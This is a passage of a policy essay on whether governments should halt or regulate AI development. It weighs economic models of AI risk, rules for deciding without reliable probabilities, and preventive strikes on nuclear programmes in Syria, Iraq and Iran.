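*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of this kind of waiting. In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that switched will be unable to go back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become.

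In the numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming at all. That figure is double the roughly 10% median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, so that it also covers lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so the overall chance of one in the first year is about 1%. When it arrives, half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage in each is between one and five times its output.

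A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds its expected loss from being trapped. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. With these figures, 20 years without one reduce the probability from 20% to about 8%. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as the probability falls.

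If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the whole economy should ideally take about 40 years to switch. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the potential damage grows with the technology's abilities. A technology that improves faster also provides a larger share of its benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses less of the total. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster progress instead favours faster adoption.

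Without regulation, companies switch to the new technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct this. If such a tax is impractical, a government can still improve on no regulation by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same rate however little it uses the technology. That is plausible for dangers researchers can find in a laboratory, but much less so for slow effects on schools or politics, which may appear only when many people use AI. A decade without visible harm would provide little reassurance about those effects if hardly anyone had used AI during it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up learning, which would favour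 experiments in a few sectors, but also that early use might increase the risk.

Their model is about using AI, but a halt would stop companies from training more capable systems. If training alone could cause a catastrophe, keeping AI out of hospitals and power stations would not prevent it.

### How much is it worth spending?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. US agencies value an average life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person of about $85,000.

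Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output as they limited their activity to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison shows that people have already accepted large costs to avoid a risk smaller than many experts' estimates for AI, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

The main version of the model has a 1% risk of extinction that occurs once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Each further dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation places no value on future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the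 best level of spending to 29.5% of output.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values for the risk, the value of life, the length of the dangerous period and the effectiveness of spending. The risk ranged from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but in 33% it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

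The model therefore also has a threshold. If the other figures in the main version stay the same, spending nothing is best when the risk is below about 0.24%. Above that, the best amount to spend rises steeply, to 8.3% of output at a risk of 0.5%.

Jones's valuation of life is standard, but the effectiveness of spending is an assumption, because nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research reduces the risk of extinction. In the United States, 15.8% of output is more than $4 trillion a year, and there may not be enough useful projects or trained people to spend it on. A smaller programme can be justified with much less optimistic assumptions. Using Jones's values, spending 1% of output a year for ten years is worth the cost if it reduces the risk of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points.

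In an earlier paper, Jones asked what one-time risk of killing everyone people should accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. If AI also reduced mortality, fairly large risks could be worth taking. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online extension of that model by another writer, adds the possibility of pausing to work on safety, and of economic growth without AI. Both weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because taking the risk is no longer the only alternative to giving up the benefits.

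### Counting only people alive now

Some people who want more spending on catastrophic risk are longtermists, meaning that they are particularly concerned with humanity's distant future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think that a democratic government can't base its policy on that concern. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on the living for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept this. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more than governments do.

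They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take three risks for the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a global catastrophe over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant.

They then propose a package of measures for the United States, including vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they expect it to cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes as follows:

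| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Reduction in each American's risk of death | 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved on average, in a population of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life, the lowest official figure | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |

The benefit exceeds the cost even if only Americans already alive count. They would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, a share worth $517 billion. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

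The estimated reduction in risk is the weakest figure. It rests on a thought experiment in which readers imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Many people will find that plausible, but it hasn't been measured. On the cautious figures, the package isn't worthwhile if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

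The case for the package also depends on the total risk. Cutting a 1.85% risk by 0.1 percentage points removes about one-twentieth of it. If the package would remove the same share of a smaller risk, then by the threshold formula the risk over the decade must be at least about 1.1% to justify the package on the cautious figures. Someone who thinks Ord's estimates are twice as high as they should be would therefore reject the package on those figures, but not on the more generous ones.

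Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley therefore make a good case for buying cheap protection against several dangers at once. They don't show that halting AI would be worth the cost, because a halt would cost far more and people disagree about how much danger it would remove.

### Two governments and one reactor

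In 2007 the United States and Israel examined much the same evidence about a building in the Syrian desert and made opposite decisions. American agencies had been watching the site, near al Kibar on the Euphrates, since 2005 without knowing what it was for. In April 2007, according to Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, Israeli officials shared dozens of photographs taken inside and outside the building. The photographs showed what looked like a copy of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, which had produced plutonium for a bomb. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President Bush to destroy the building.

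After the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, the Americans checked the evidence with unusual care. They gave the pictures to an outside analyst without telling him where the building was, and within days he identified it as a North Korean reactor. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told a second team to prove that the building was something else. The team considered chemical weapons, rockets and a presidential vanity project, but the best alternative it found was a fake reactor.

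US intelligence officials described the agencies' conclusions in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008).

| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear matters | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium |
| The reactor was for a weapons programme | Low |

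The "low" confidence level described how much direct evidence the officials had, not how likely they thought a weapons programme was. They said they believed the reactor was for weapons, because it was not set up to produce electricity, was poorly suited to research, and had no other purpose they could think of. But they had found no work on designing a weapon and no plant nearby for extracting plutonium from used fuel.

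Bush told Olmert that he could not justify an attack "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". Zenko reports that Bush's main concern was that attacking another Muslim country would damage American interests. Vice President Cheney disagreed. After Hayden presented these conclusions, Cheney argued for an American strike (Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

Bush and Olmert could have agreed about the probability and still reached different decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both thought it 70% likely that Syria would use the reactor to build a bomb, and that a strike would halve the danger. If a Syrian bomb would do Israel 100 units of harm and a strike would do it 10, Israel's threshold is 20%, so it should strike. If a bomb would do the United States 20 units of harm and a strike would do it 8, the American threshold is 80%, so it should not. Israel did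 have more at stake. It regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence, while the United States did not face the same danger and had troops fighting a war next door in Iraq.

The United States and Israel also judged the value of waiting differently. Thin evidence is a reason to wait, because new information is more likely to change the conclusion. The United States planned to reveal the reactor publicly and press Syria to dismantle it, backed by the threat of force. The CIA had also considered sabotage but thought it unlikely to work. But American officials believed the reactor could start at any moment, although weeks or months of testing were more likely. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

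Nineteen years later, inspectors confirmed much of what the agencies had believed. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new government let the IAEA visit the site and other locations. ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that the IAEA found Syria had failed to declare the reactor, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*, the inspectors found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, 55 tons of it in fuel rods. A reporter had asked at the 2008 briefing where Syria would get its uranium, and the officials had no answer they could share.

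Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said a reactor of this type was "very efficient" at producing material for nuclear weapons. His statement strongly supports the conclusion in which the agencies had low confidence, although a suitable reactor does not prove that Syria had designed a bomb.

Unlike the invasion of Iraq, the strike was therefore not a false alarm, but it was still a gamble. American officials kept the evidence from the public for more than seven months because they feared that Syria would feel pressure to retaliate and start a wider war. No such war followed, but a single good outcome is weak evidence of how likely a bad one was. No one can know whether the American plan would have worked, because Israel destroyed the reactor before Bush could try it.

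## Choosing when no probability can be trusted

American and Israeli officials could compare the building in Syria with a real reactor in North Korea, but there is no earlier AI catastrophe to use for comparison. The threshold formula still requires a probability, and if that probability is a guess, the result is also a guess. Decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing without a probability, some of which closely resemble the reasoning behind preventive war.

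### From risk to deep uncertainty

An urn holds 250 balls, some blue and some green. You win $1,000 if you draw a blue ball and lose $1,000 if you draw a green one. If you know that 150 are blue, you face ordinary risk and can calculate that the bet is a good one. If you know nothing about the mixture, you know the possible outcomes but have no basis for saying how likely each one is. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. Sunstein, a legal scholar, gives the urn example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). He thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, but that regulators may face it early in a pandemic or when a new technology appears.

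Deep uncertainty also covers a worse case, in which there may be outcomes nobody has thought of. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, cite a standard definition that includes both the case in which people can list the plausible outcomes but can't rank them by likelihood, and the case in which they know only that they don't know. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, place frontier AI in the second case. Regulators assessing a new drug already know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often the drug causes it, whereas nobody can list all the harms from frontier AI.

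Sometimes people can't agree on a probability but can agree on a range, and the range may be enough to decide. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. A government should adopt it even without knowing where in that range the benefits fall. Now suppose everyone agrees that the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 0.8% and 20%. A disclosure rule that is worthwhile above 0.5% is justified, and a war that needs a probability above 50% is not. The range doesn't settle whether a halt with a threshold of 2% is justified, so the government needs some other way to decide.

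### Should governments use the estimates at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting how often similar things have happened, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI. A forecaster can also derive a probability from theory. Scientists combine the two methods for asteroids, since they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how rare the large ones are. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and politics will develop.

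That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

A government can't rely on a good track record to decide whose guess about a rare event to trust, because errors about rare events barely change a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never gives an answer below 1%. With the Brier score, it could take about a trillion forecasts to be confident that the other forecaster was better.

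Their argument is also about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason they could accept, and someone else's guess is not one. This is a strong objection to basing a halt on a survey. It is much weaker against a disclosure rule, which places little burden on anyone. A government also owes an explanation to the people it leaves exposed to a danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor then claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which goes further than their argument allows. As one reader commented under the essay, if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to also help if the risk is high.

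Some economists reply that nobody can avoid using a probability. If a halt would cost $1 trillion and avert $50 trillion in losses should a catastrophe otherwise occur, a government that rejects it is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 2%. Milton Friedman wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He quotes the political theorist Jon Elster, who pointed out that a political scientist could be persuaded to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would think of acting on it.

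Sunstein is right that an implied probability is not evidence about the world, but it can expose an inconsistency. If ministers say the risk is 10% but reject a halt they agree is worthwhile above 2%, they should explain what other reason they have.

A simple way to supply a missing probability is to treat every outcome as equally likely, but the result depends on how the outcomes are listed. If they are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is 50%. Splitting catastrophe into "misuse" and "loss of control" raises it to 67% without any new evidence.

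### Preparing for the worst case

Other rules use only the size of the losses. Suppose again that a catastrophe would cost 100, and that a halt would cost 1 and prevent half the damage. The government can also pay 0.2 for a testing programme. If the danger comes with warning, the tests find it and the government halts in time; otherwise, the tests miss it.

| | No danger | Danger with warning | Danger without warning | Worst loss | Largest regret |
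|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| **Test** | 0.2 | 51.2 | 100.2 | 100.2 | 49.2 |
| **Halt** | 1 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 1 |

Under the maximin rule, the government picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst losses are 100, 100.2 and 51, so it halts.

Under minimax regret, the government works out how much more each option loses in each case than the best option for that case. This difference is the option's regret. If the danger comes with warning, for example, the best option is the halt, which loses 51. Doing nothing loses 100, so its regret is 49. The government then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The halt's largest regret is 1, the loss from an unnecessary halt, so the government halts under this rule too.

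Neither rule requires an estimate of how likely the danger is, so both can be used when nobody knows. For the same reason, they can lead to absurd decisions. Sunstein imagines a new technology that might bring benefits of $2 billion a year or, at worst, a loss of $10 million. A government following maximin would ban it. He also imagines a country facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with several lesser disasters it knows are up to 90% likely. If it spends all its money on the catastrophes, it will have none left for the disasters it can confidently expect.

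The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense only in special circumstances, and gave three conditions that favour it: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the other options. Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. In one you get $100 or get shot, and in the other you get $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds, the extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot.

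Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear*, turned this idea into an Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Under this principle, when citizens face catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, regulators should identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them. His 2024 article adds that maximin is most sensible when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the options offer similar gains, and following the rule doesn't itself cause very large losses.

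Compulsory testing of frontier AI fits these conditions fairly well, because its burden is small compared with the harm it might prevent. A lasting ban doesn't, because people care a great deal about the medical and economic benefits they would lose. A short halt falls between the two.

Past applications of maximin are a reason for caution. Elster recommended it for decisions about nuclear power, and Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for it. Sunstein says both examples now look "badly out of date". People who feared the worst from these technologies could easily underestimate what society would lose without them, such as cheap food for the very poor.

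### Danger on every side

The three cases in the table leave out the possibility that the halt itself causes a disaster, for instance by provoking a war. Suppose AI was never dangerous, but the halt leads to a loss of 100 on top of the loss of 1 from halting.

| | Halt brings disaster | Worst loss in all four cases | Largest regret in all four cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 100 | 49 |
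| **Test** | 0.2 | 100.2 | 49.2 |
| **Halt** | 101 | 101 | 101 |

Under both rules the government now does nothing, but under maximin this is only because 101 is larger than 100. If the disaster caused by the halt brought the total loss to 99 instead, a government using maximin would choose the halt again. A government using minimax regret would still do nothing, because the halt's maximum regret would be 99, much larger than the 49 for doing nothing.

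The switch happens however unlikely the fourth case is. Opponents of a halt therefore only have to describe one way it could end in disaster, and supporters can counter this by getting that case excluded. Gardiner would count only "credible" threats, but as Sunstein notes, dismissing a threat as unrealistic already means judging its probability to be low. Under these rules, a government still has to judge probabilities, but it does so earlier, when officials decide which cases to include, and there the judgement can be harder for outsiders to see.

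The precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties, has the same difficulty. Under its weak form, set out in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers this sensible. The weak form defeats the argument that nobody may regulate AI until scientists have proved the danger, but it doesn't help much with choosing a measure, because a government still has to work out which ones are cost-effective.

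The strong form of the precautionary principle requires anyone who wants to do something risky to prove that it is safe, or the government may restrict or ban it. Given the four cases in the table, nobody can show that any of the options is safe. Doing nothing and testing could each end in an AI catastrophe, and the halt could end in a different disaster. If the principle applies to governments as well as companies, it forbids all three. For this reason, Sunstein calls the principle incoherent in *Laws of Fear*. It seems to give clear guidance only when people ignore the dangers of the precaution itself.

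Supporters can answer that the principle is meant for people who create new dangers, such as a company building a powerful AI system, and not for a regulator who stops them. This is a reasonable rule about who should have to produce evidence. But it doesn't make the halt any safer, and deaths in a war that the halt provoked would matter as much as deaths caused by the AI system.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Druzin and his co-authors derive this duty from the right to life and the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Their premise is that the probability of extinction is unknown but greater than zero. The probability that a badly designed halt to AI development leads to nuclear war is also greater than zero, so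 the premise can support a duty to take the danger seriously but can't show which measure a state should take.

The Anti-Catastrophe Principle does better because Sunstein limits it to cases where one option's worst outcome is much worse than another's. With three cases, the worst loss is 100 from doing nothing and 51 from the halt, so the principle favours the halt. With four, the worst losses are 100 and 101, so it favours neither. The government would then have to find out whether the fourth case is realistic.

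### Policies that do tolerably well in most futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making for problems of this kind. Analysts begin with several policies rather than a prediction of the future, and use a computer to look for futures in which each policy fails.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe how Robalino and Lempert used the method in 2000 to compare three climate policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and a combination of both. Robalino and Lempert built a model in which many simulated energy users made decisions that affected the economy and one another. Some of the numbers in the model were well known, but for others the data gave only a range. They used a search program to pick out 1,611 combinations of plausible values, and identified the five quantities that mattered most to the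 choice. They then calculated each policy's regret as those quantities varied.

The combination could do better than the tax alone if energy users differed in their preferences and if the technology improved with wider use or people learned about it by adopting it. Robalino and Lempert also mapped how likely severe climate damage and these economic conditions had to be for the combination to be the better choice. A minister could use the map without knowing either probability exactly, and needed only to judge whether both were at least moderate. Finally, analysts using the method search for overlooked futures that would overturn the result, and revise the policies if they find any.

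Applied to the table with four cases, the method would highlight that testing fails when danger comes without warning and that the halt fails when it causes a disaster. An analyst would then look for better options, such as tests that miss fewer dangers or a halt that rival countries have agreed to join, whereas maximin and minimax regret only rank the options already on the list.

The method needs a model, and nobody has a trustworthy model of how AI will affect the world. Carpenter and colleagues suggest a way to start a list of possible futures. One group would write detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one is. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta,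 specifying the street corner, time and wind speed. A detailed story can reveal a danger nobody had considered or show that a vague fear depends on several unlikely steps.

Lempert and others often recommend choosing the policy that gives acceptable results in the widest range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad call this robust satisficing, where "satisficing" means accepting what is good enough rather than seeking the best. Suppose the government decides to accept any loss up to 60. Doing nothing is then acceptable in two of the four cases, while testing and the halt are each acceptable in three.

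Counting the cases in which an option is acceptable is much like giving each case the same probability, and it has the same problem, because the result depends on how the cases are divided. If somebody divides "danger without warning" into a biological attack and a loss of control, the halt is acceptable in four of the five cases and testing in three. If somebody instead divides the disaster caused by the halt into a war and a reckless rival taking the lead, testing is acceptable in four and the halt in three.

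Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge this, but they think the objection is easier to answer when analysts count sets of probabilities instead of futures. Exactly one future will happen, so counting futures looks like estimating their chances. But a person with incomplete evidence may have no single correct set of probabilities, and then counting the sets that favour a policy needn't implicitly estimate a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will persuade, partly because Lempert and colleagues often write as if correct probabilities exist but are unknown.

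They also compare the rule to an election in which each set of probabilities is a voter. If 60% of voters favour combining a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% favour the tax alone, the combination wins. But if the combination has two versions and its supporters split evenly between them, the tax alone wins with 40% against 30% for each version, although most voters still prefer a combination. This usually doesn't happen when voters can approve every option they find acceptable. A government choosing between no halt and several lengths of halt could make the same mistake if it counted only first choices.

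Robust satisficing is too new for anyone to have shown that it leads to better decisions over the long run. It also leaves the government to decide what loss is acceptable. Its practical advantage is that people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree on a policy.

### The one percent doctrine

Vice President Dick Cheney made the most famous statement of worst-case reasoning. In November 2001 his advisers told him that Osama bin Laden had met a former head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission shortly before the attacks of 11 September. According to Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty" (p. 62, quoted in Petzold 2006, *Summer Reading*). He added that the response mattered, not the analysis or the weight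 of the evidence.

The remark was about one lead, and Suskind turned it into a general doctrine. ABC News' *Who's Counting* column, which quotes his description, reasonably notes that a probability below 1% can sometimes justify action. If an investigation costs 0.1 and would halve a loss of 100, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.2%. Cheney had good reason to have this lead followed up urgently.

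Treating a 1% chance as a certainty is a mistake when the response is expensive. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 100, and a war costing 30 would prevent 60% of that loss. If the attack is certain, the war saves 60 and is worth its cost. If the attack is 1% likely, the war saves only 0.6 on average. A government that follows the doctrine multiplies the benefit by 100 but leaves the cost unchanged.

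Cheney's doctrine also makes intelligence almost useless. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (London Review of Books, 2008), notes that few people who thought Iraq might have banned weapons would have put the chance as low as 1%. They might have said one in three or one in five. Better analysis in 2002 might have lowered the agencies' estimate from near-certainty to a figure like that, but under the doctrine only near-proof that Iraq had disarmed could have prevented the war.

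Anyone who applies the doctrine to the threat should also apply it to the response. If an invasion has a 1% chance of leading to a nuclear attack, the government must treat the attack as certain too, and the doctrine then forbids the invasion it seemed to require.

Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, make a similar criticism of the Bush administration's 2002 security strategy, which they describe as the precautionary principle applied to terrorism. Bush said that waiting for threats to materialise fully would mean waiting too long. That year, the European Union's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said that people who smell smoke don't wait until the house is burning. Yet the administration rejected precaution on climate change, and Joschka Fischer, a leading German Green, demanded firm evidence before a war. Stern and Wiener observe that the political right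 tends to favour precaution in national security and the left to oppose it, and that the reverse is true for health and the environment.

They don't claim that governments should ignore unlikely attacks. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people amounts to 5,000 deaths a year on average, and they would add to that figure because people find a single mass disaster worse than the same number of separate deaths. They object that the administration looked at only one danger. They would weigh the reduction in that danger, and any side benefits, against the cost of the action and the new dangers it creates.

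Some of this information was available before the invasion of Iraq. The economist William Nordhaus had estimated that the war would cost the United States between about $100 billion and $1.9 trillion over ten years, while the administration appeared to expect less than $100 billion. The new dangers included a training ground for terrorists and a stronger reason for Iran and North Korea to develop nuclear weapons quickly. Stern and Wiener doubt that anyone in government weighed all this carefully before the decision.

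The method also requires guesses, and an official who wants a war can underestimate the new dangers it would create. But a written list of those dangers gives critics specific claims to challenge. The same kind of list would be useful for a decision to halt AI development or a decision not to.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Multiplying probabilities by losses correctly can still lead to conclusions like Cheney's if the loss is large enough. Suppose extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 10,000 lives. Almost any extinction scenario could justify action on this basis, because nobody can prove that its probability is lower than one in a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is enough reason to believe in God.

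One response is to ignore probabilities below some minimum, as Dipert would for war. The minimum is hard to apply fairly, because people can divide a risk into smaller pieces. A danger with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a one-in-36,500 chance on any given day. A government that looked at one day at a time and ignored anything below one in 10,000 would never act, though the danger would have a 63% chance of happening within a century. The government should therefore apply the minimum to the total risk over the period its policy covers. It would still have to choose the minimum, which cannot be calculated.

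Another response is to look for equally tiny probabilities on the other side. Halting AI development might prevent AI from destroying humanity, or it might delay an invention that would have saved humanity from something else. If there is no evidence for either possibility, their vast stakes give no reason to prefer one policy to the other. The two may not cancel out exactly, but a government with no evidence can't tell which is larger. To justify choosing one, someone must describe how the harm would happen and point to observations that are more likely if that account is true.

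Many warnings about AI don't depend on tiny probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and even the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%, or about one in 260. Passengers would refuse to board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these figures are unfounded, not that they are too small to matter.

A reader can tell which complaint applies by leaving future generations out of the calculation. The spending that Shulman and Thornley propose is still worthwhile on their figures when they count only Americans alive today, so a critic has to dispute the figures. If sabotaging a foreign data centre is worthwhile only when its supporters count trillions of people who may never exist, the same method would justify sabotaging almost anything.

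## Checking whether the action would work

Supporters of sabotaging a data centre also have to show that it would reduce the danger, however large the stakes. Just war doctrine similarly requires every war to have a reasonable prospect of success. The threshold formula represents effectiveness as the share of the danger that acting removes. A measure that adds to the danger cannot be justified, no matter how probable the harm is.

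An attack on a reactor or a missile factory is meant to prevent a harm that might come years later, and whether it does depends on what the other side does next. Governments, however, often describe success as hitting the target. Attacks on nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran destroyed most of their targets, but people still argue about whether the attacks made a bomb less likely.

### Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Critics of the strike argue that the reactor was poorly suited to this. Iraq also depended on foreign suppliers for its fuel, and they would probably have stopped supplying it if Iraq had diverted plutonium to weapons.

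Thirty years later, Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* used several new Iraqi sources to assess the strike and found "mixed effects". The strike led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme, which it had not had before. It also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium in a reactor. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the work. The programme was grossly inefficient, but after a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

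Outsiders learned this only after the 1991 Gulf War. *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an opinion piece against bombing Iran in The American Conservative, describes how surprised UN inspectors were by the programme's size and by how close it had come to success. That surprise helps explain why American analysts overestimated Iraq's weapons in 2002, so the strike probably contributed to that mistake by driving the work into hiding.

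Defenders of the strike argue that it gained decisive time. If Osirak had been running for most of the 1980s, they say, the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait after the 1990 invasion might have faced an enemy with nuclear weapons. Braut-Hegghammer's finding that Iraq had to take a slower route supports part of this argument. But the delay was decisive only because Saddam then started a war that led to the destruction of the secret programme, and Israel could not have known in 1981 that he would.

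The disagreement is about what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Suppose a government has a 30% chance of trying to build a bomb, and a 50% chance of succeeding within ten years if it tries. The overall chance of a bomb is 15%. A strike forces it to use a slower method, which halves its chance of success to 25%, but makes it 90% likely to try. The overall chance rises to 22.5%. If the government was already 80% likely to try, however, the overall chance without a strike is 40%, and the same strike cuts it to 22.5%.

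These numbers are invented, but they show how both sides can accept the same history. The absence of a weapons programme before 1981 supports the critics but doesn't prove them right, because a ruler may intend to start one later.

The political scientist Scott Silverstone uses Osirak as an example of what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which a military operation succeeds but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. Strikes don't always have this result. Syria is not known to have built another reactor after Israel bombed the one near al Kibar in 2007, perhaps because it had relied so heavily on North Korean help. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that limited strikes may halt a programme temporarily, but that a state with advanced nuclear abilities may respond by intensifying its efforts. Strikes can also give the attacker a false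 sense of security.

An attacker must compare all this with what might happen if it waits. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, lists the risks of a strike, including sanctions, missile attacks and all-out war. It also notes that less drastic solutions may appear over time. A hostile government may fall, or the major powers may stop its programme, as they did in Libya.

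### The strikes on Iran

Iran's programme was far more advanced than Iraq's had been in 1981. USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances* reproduces the official American assessment that, as of September 2024, Iran was not building a nuclear weapon but had put itself in a better position to do so. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% that weapons need. The IAEA calculated that this would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

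Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined. Over 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran had told the IAEA on 12 June about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors had planned to visit it the day the bombing started.

The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. This time President Trump said on 4 March, "If we didn't hit within two weeks, they would've had a nuclear weapon" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump says Iran was two weeks away from nuclear weapon*, 2026).

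His own intelligence officials had reached a different conclusion. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate in written testimony that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it (Time, 2026). At the hearing, she said that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and "maintained intention" to restore enrichment (Al-Monitor, 2026). Both statements can be true if Iran was clearing up the sites without rebuilding the plants, but neither supports a two-week deadline.

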